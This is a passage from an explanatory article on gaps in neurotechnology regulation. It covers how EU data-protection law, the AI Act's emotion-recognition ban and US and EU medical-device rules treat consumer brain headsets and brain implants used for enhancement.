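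The EU's general data-protection law gives extra protection to certain kinds of data, including health data and biometric data used to identify people. A hospital's brain recordings clearly count as health data, but those from a gaming headset may not. The European Brain Council's *Event highlights a European strategy for neurotechnology* reports that Maurizio Mensi, a member of an EU advisory committee, called this uncertainty one of two critical gaps. Since February 2025 the AI Act has also banned systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or school, except for medical or safety reasons. Its preamble excludes physical states such as fatigue from "emotions", and it's unclear whether a worker's concentration would count as an emotion.

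### Where medical-device rules leave enhancement uncovered

The other gap Mensi identifies is the grey area between wellness and medicine. In the United States, whether the FDA regulates a product depends largely on what its maker intends it to do. An implant sold to improve a healthy person's memory would probably count as a medical device, because the law covers products meant to affect how the body functions. The FDA usually does not review a headband sold for relaxation or focus, because it is a low-risk wellness product. In the EU, the medical-device rules cover a product with no medical purpose if it stimulates the brain through the skull, but not if it only records brain activity.

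The British citizens' jury drew a similar line. Its members accepted lower barriers for consumer devices that only read brain signals, but wanted much stricter testing for any device that can send signals to the brain. This distinction makes sense for physical safety but does less for privacy, since read-only devices still collect neural data.

Even where regulators review an implant, they consider only whether it is safe and works for the person who gets it, not whether it will put pressure on that person's colleagues, widen the gap between rich and poor, or give an AI company more data and customers. UNESCO wants governments to decide which enhancement uses to allow, but Gordon and Seth expect the line between treatment and enhancement to be very hard to draw in practice.

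Brain implants may move from treatment to enhancement most easily through ordinary medical practice. Doctors in the United States can generally use an approved device for purposes the FDA never reviewed. If the agency approved a speech or cursor implant for people with paralysis, a surgeon could legally offer it to a healthy person who wanted to work faster with AI, even if no trial had tested its effects on a healthy brain.
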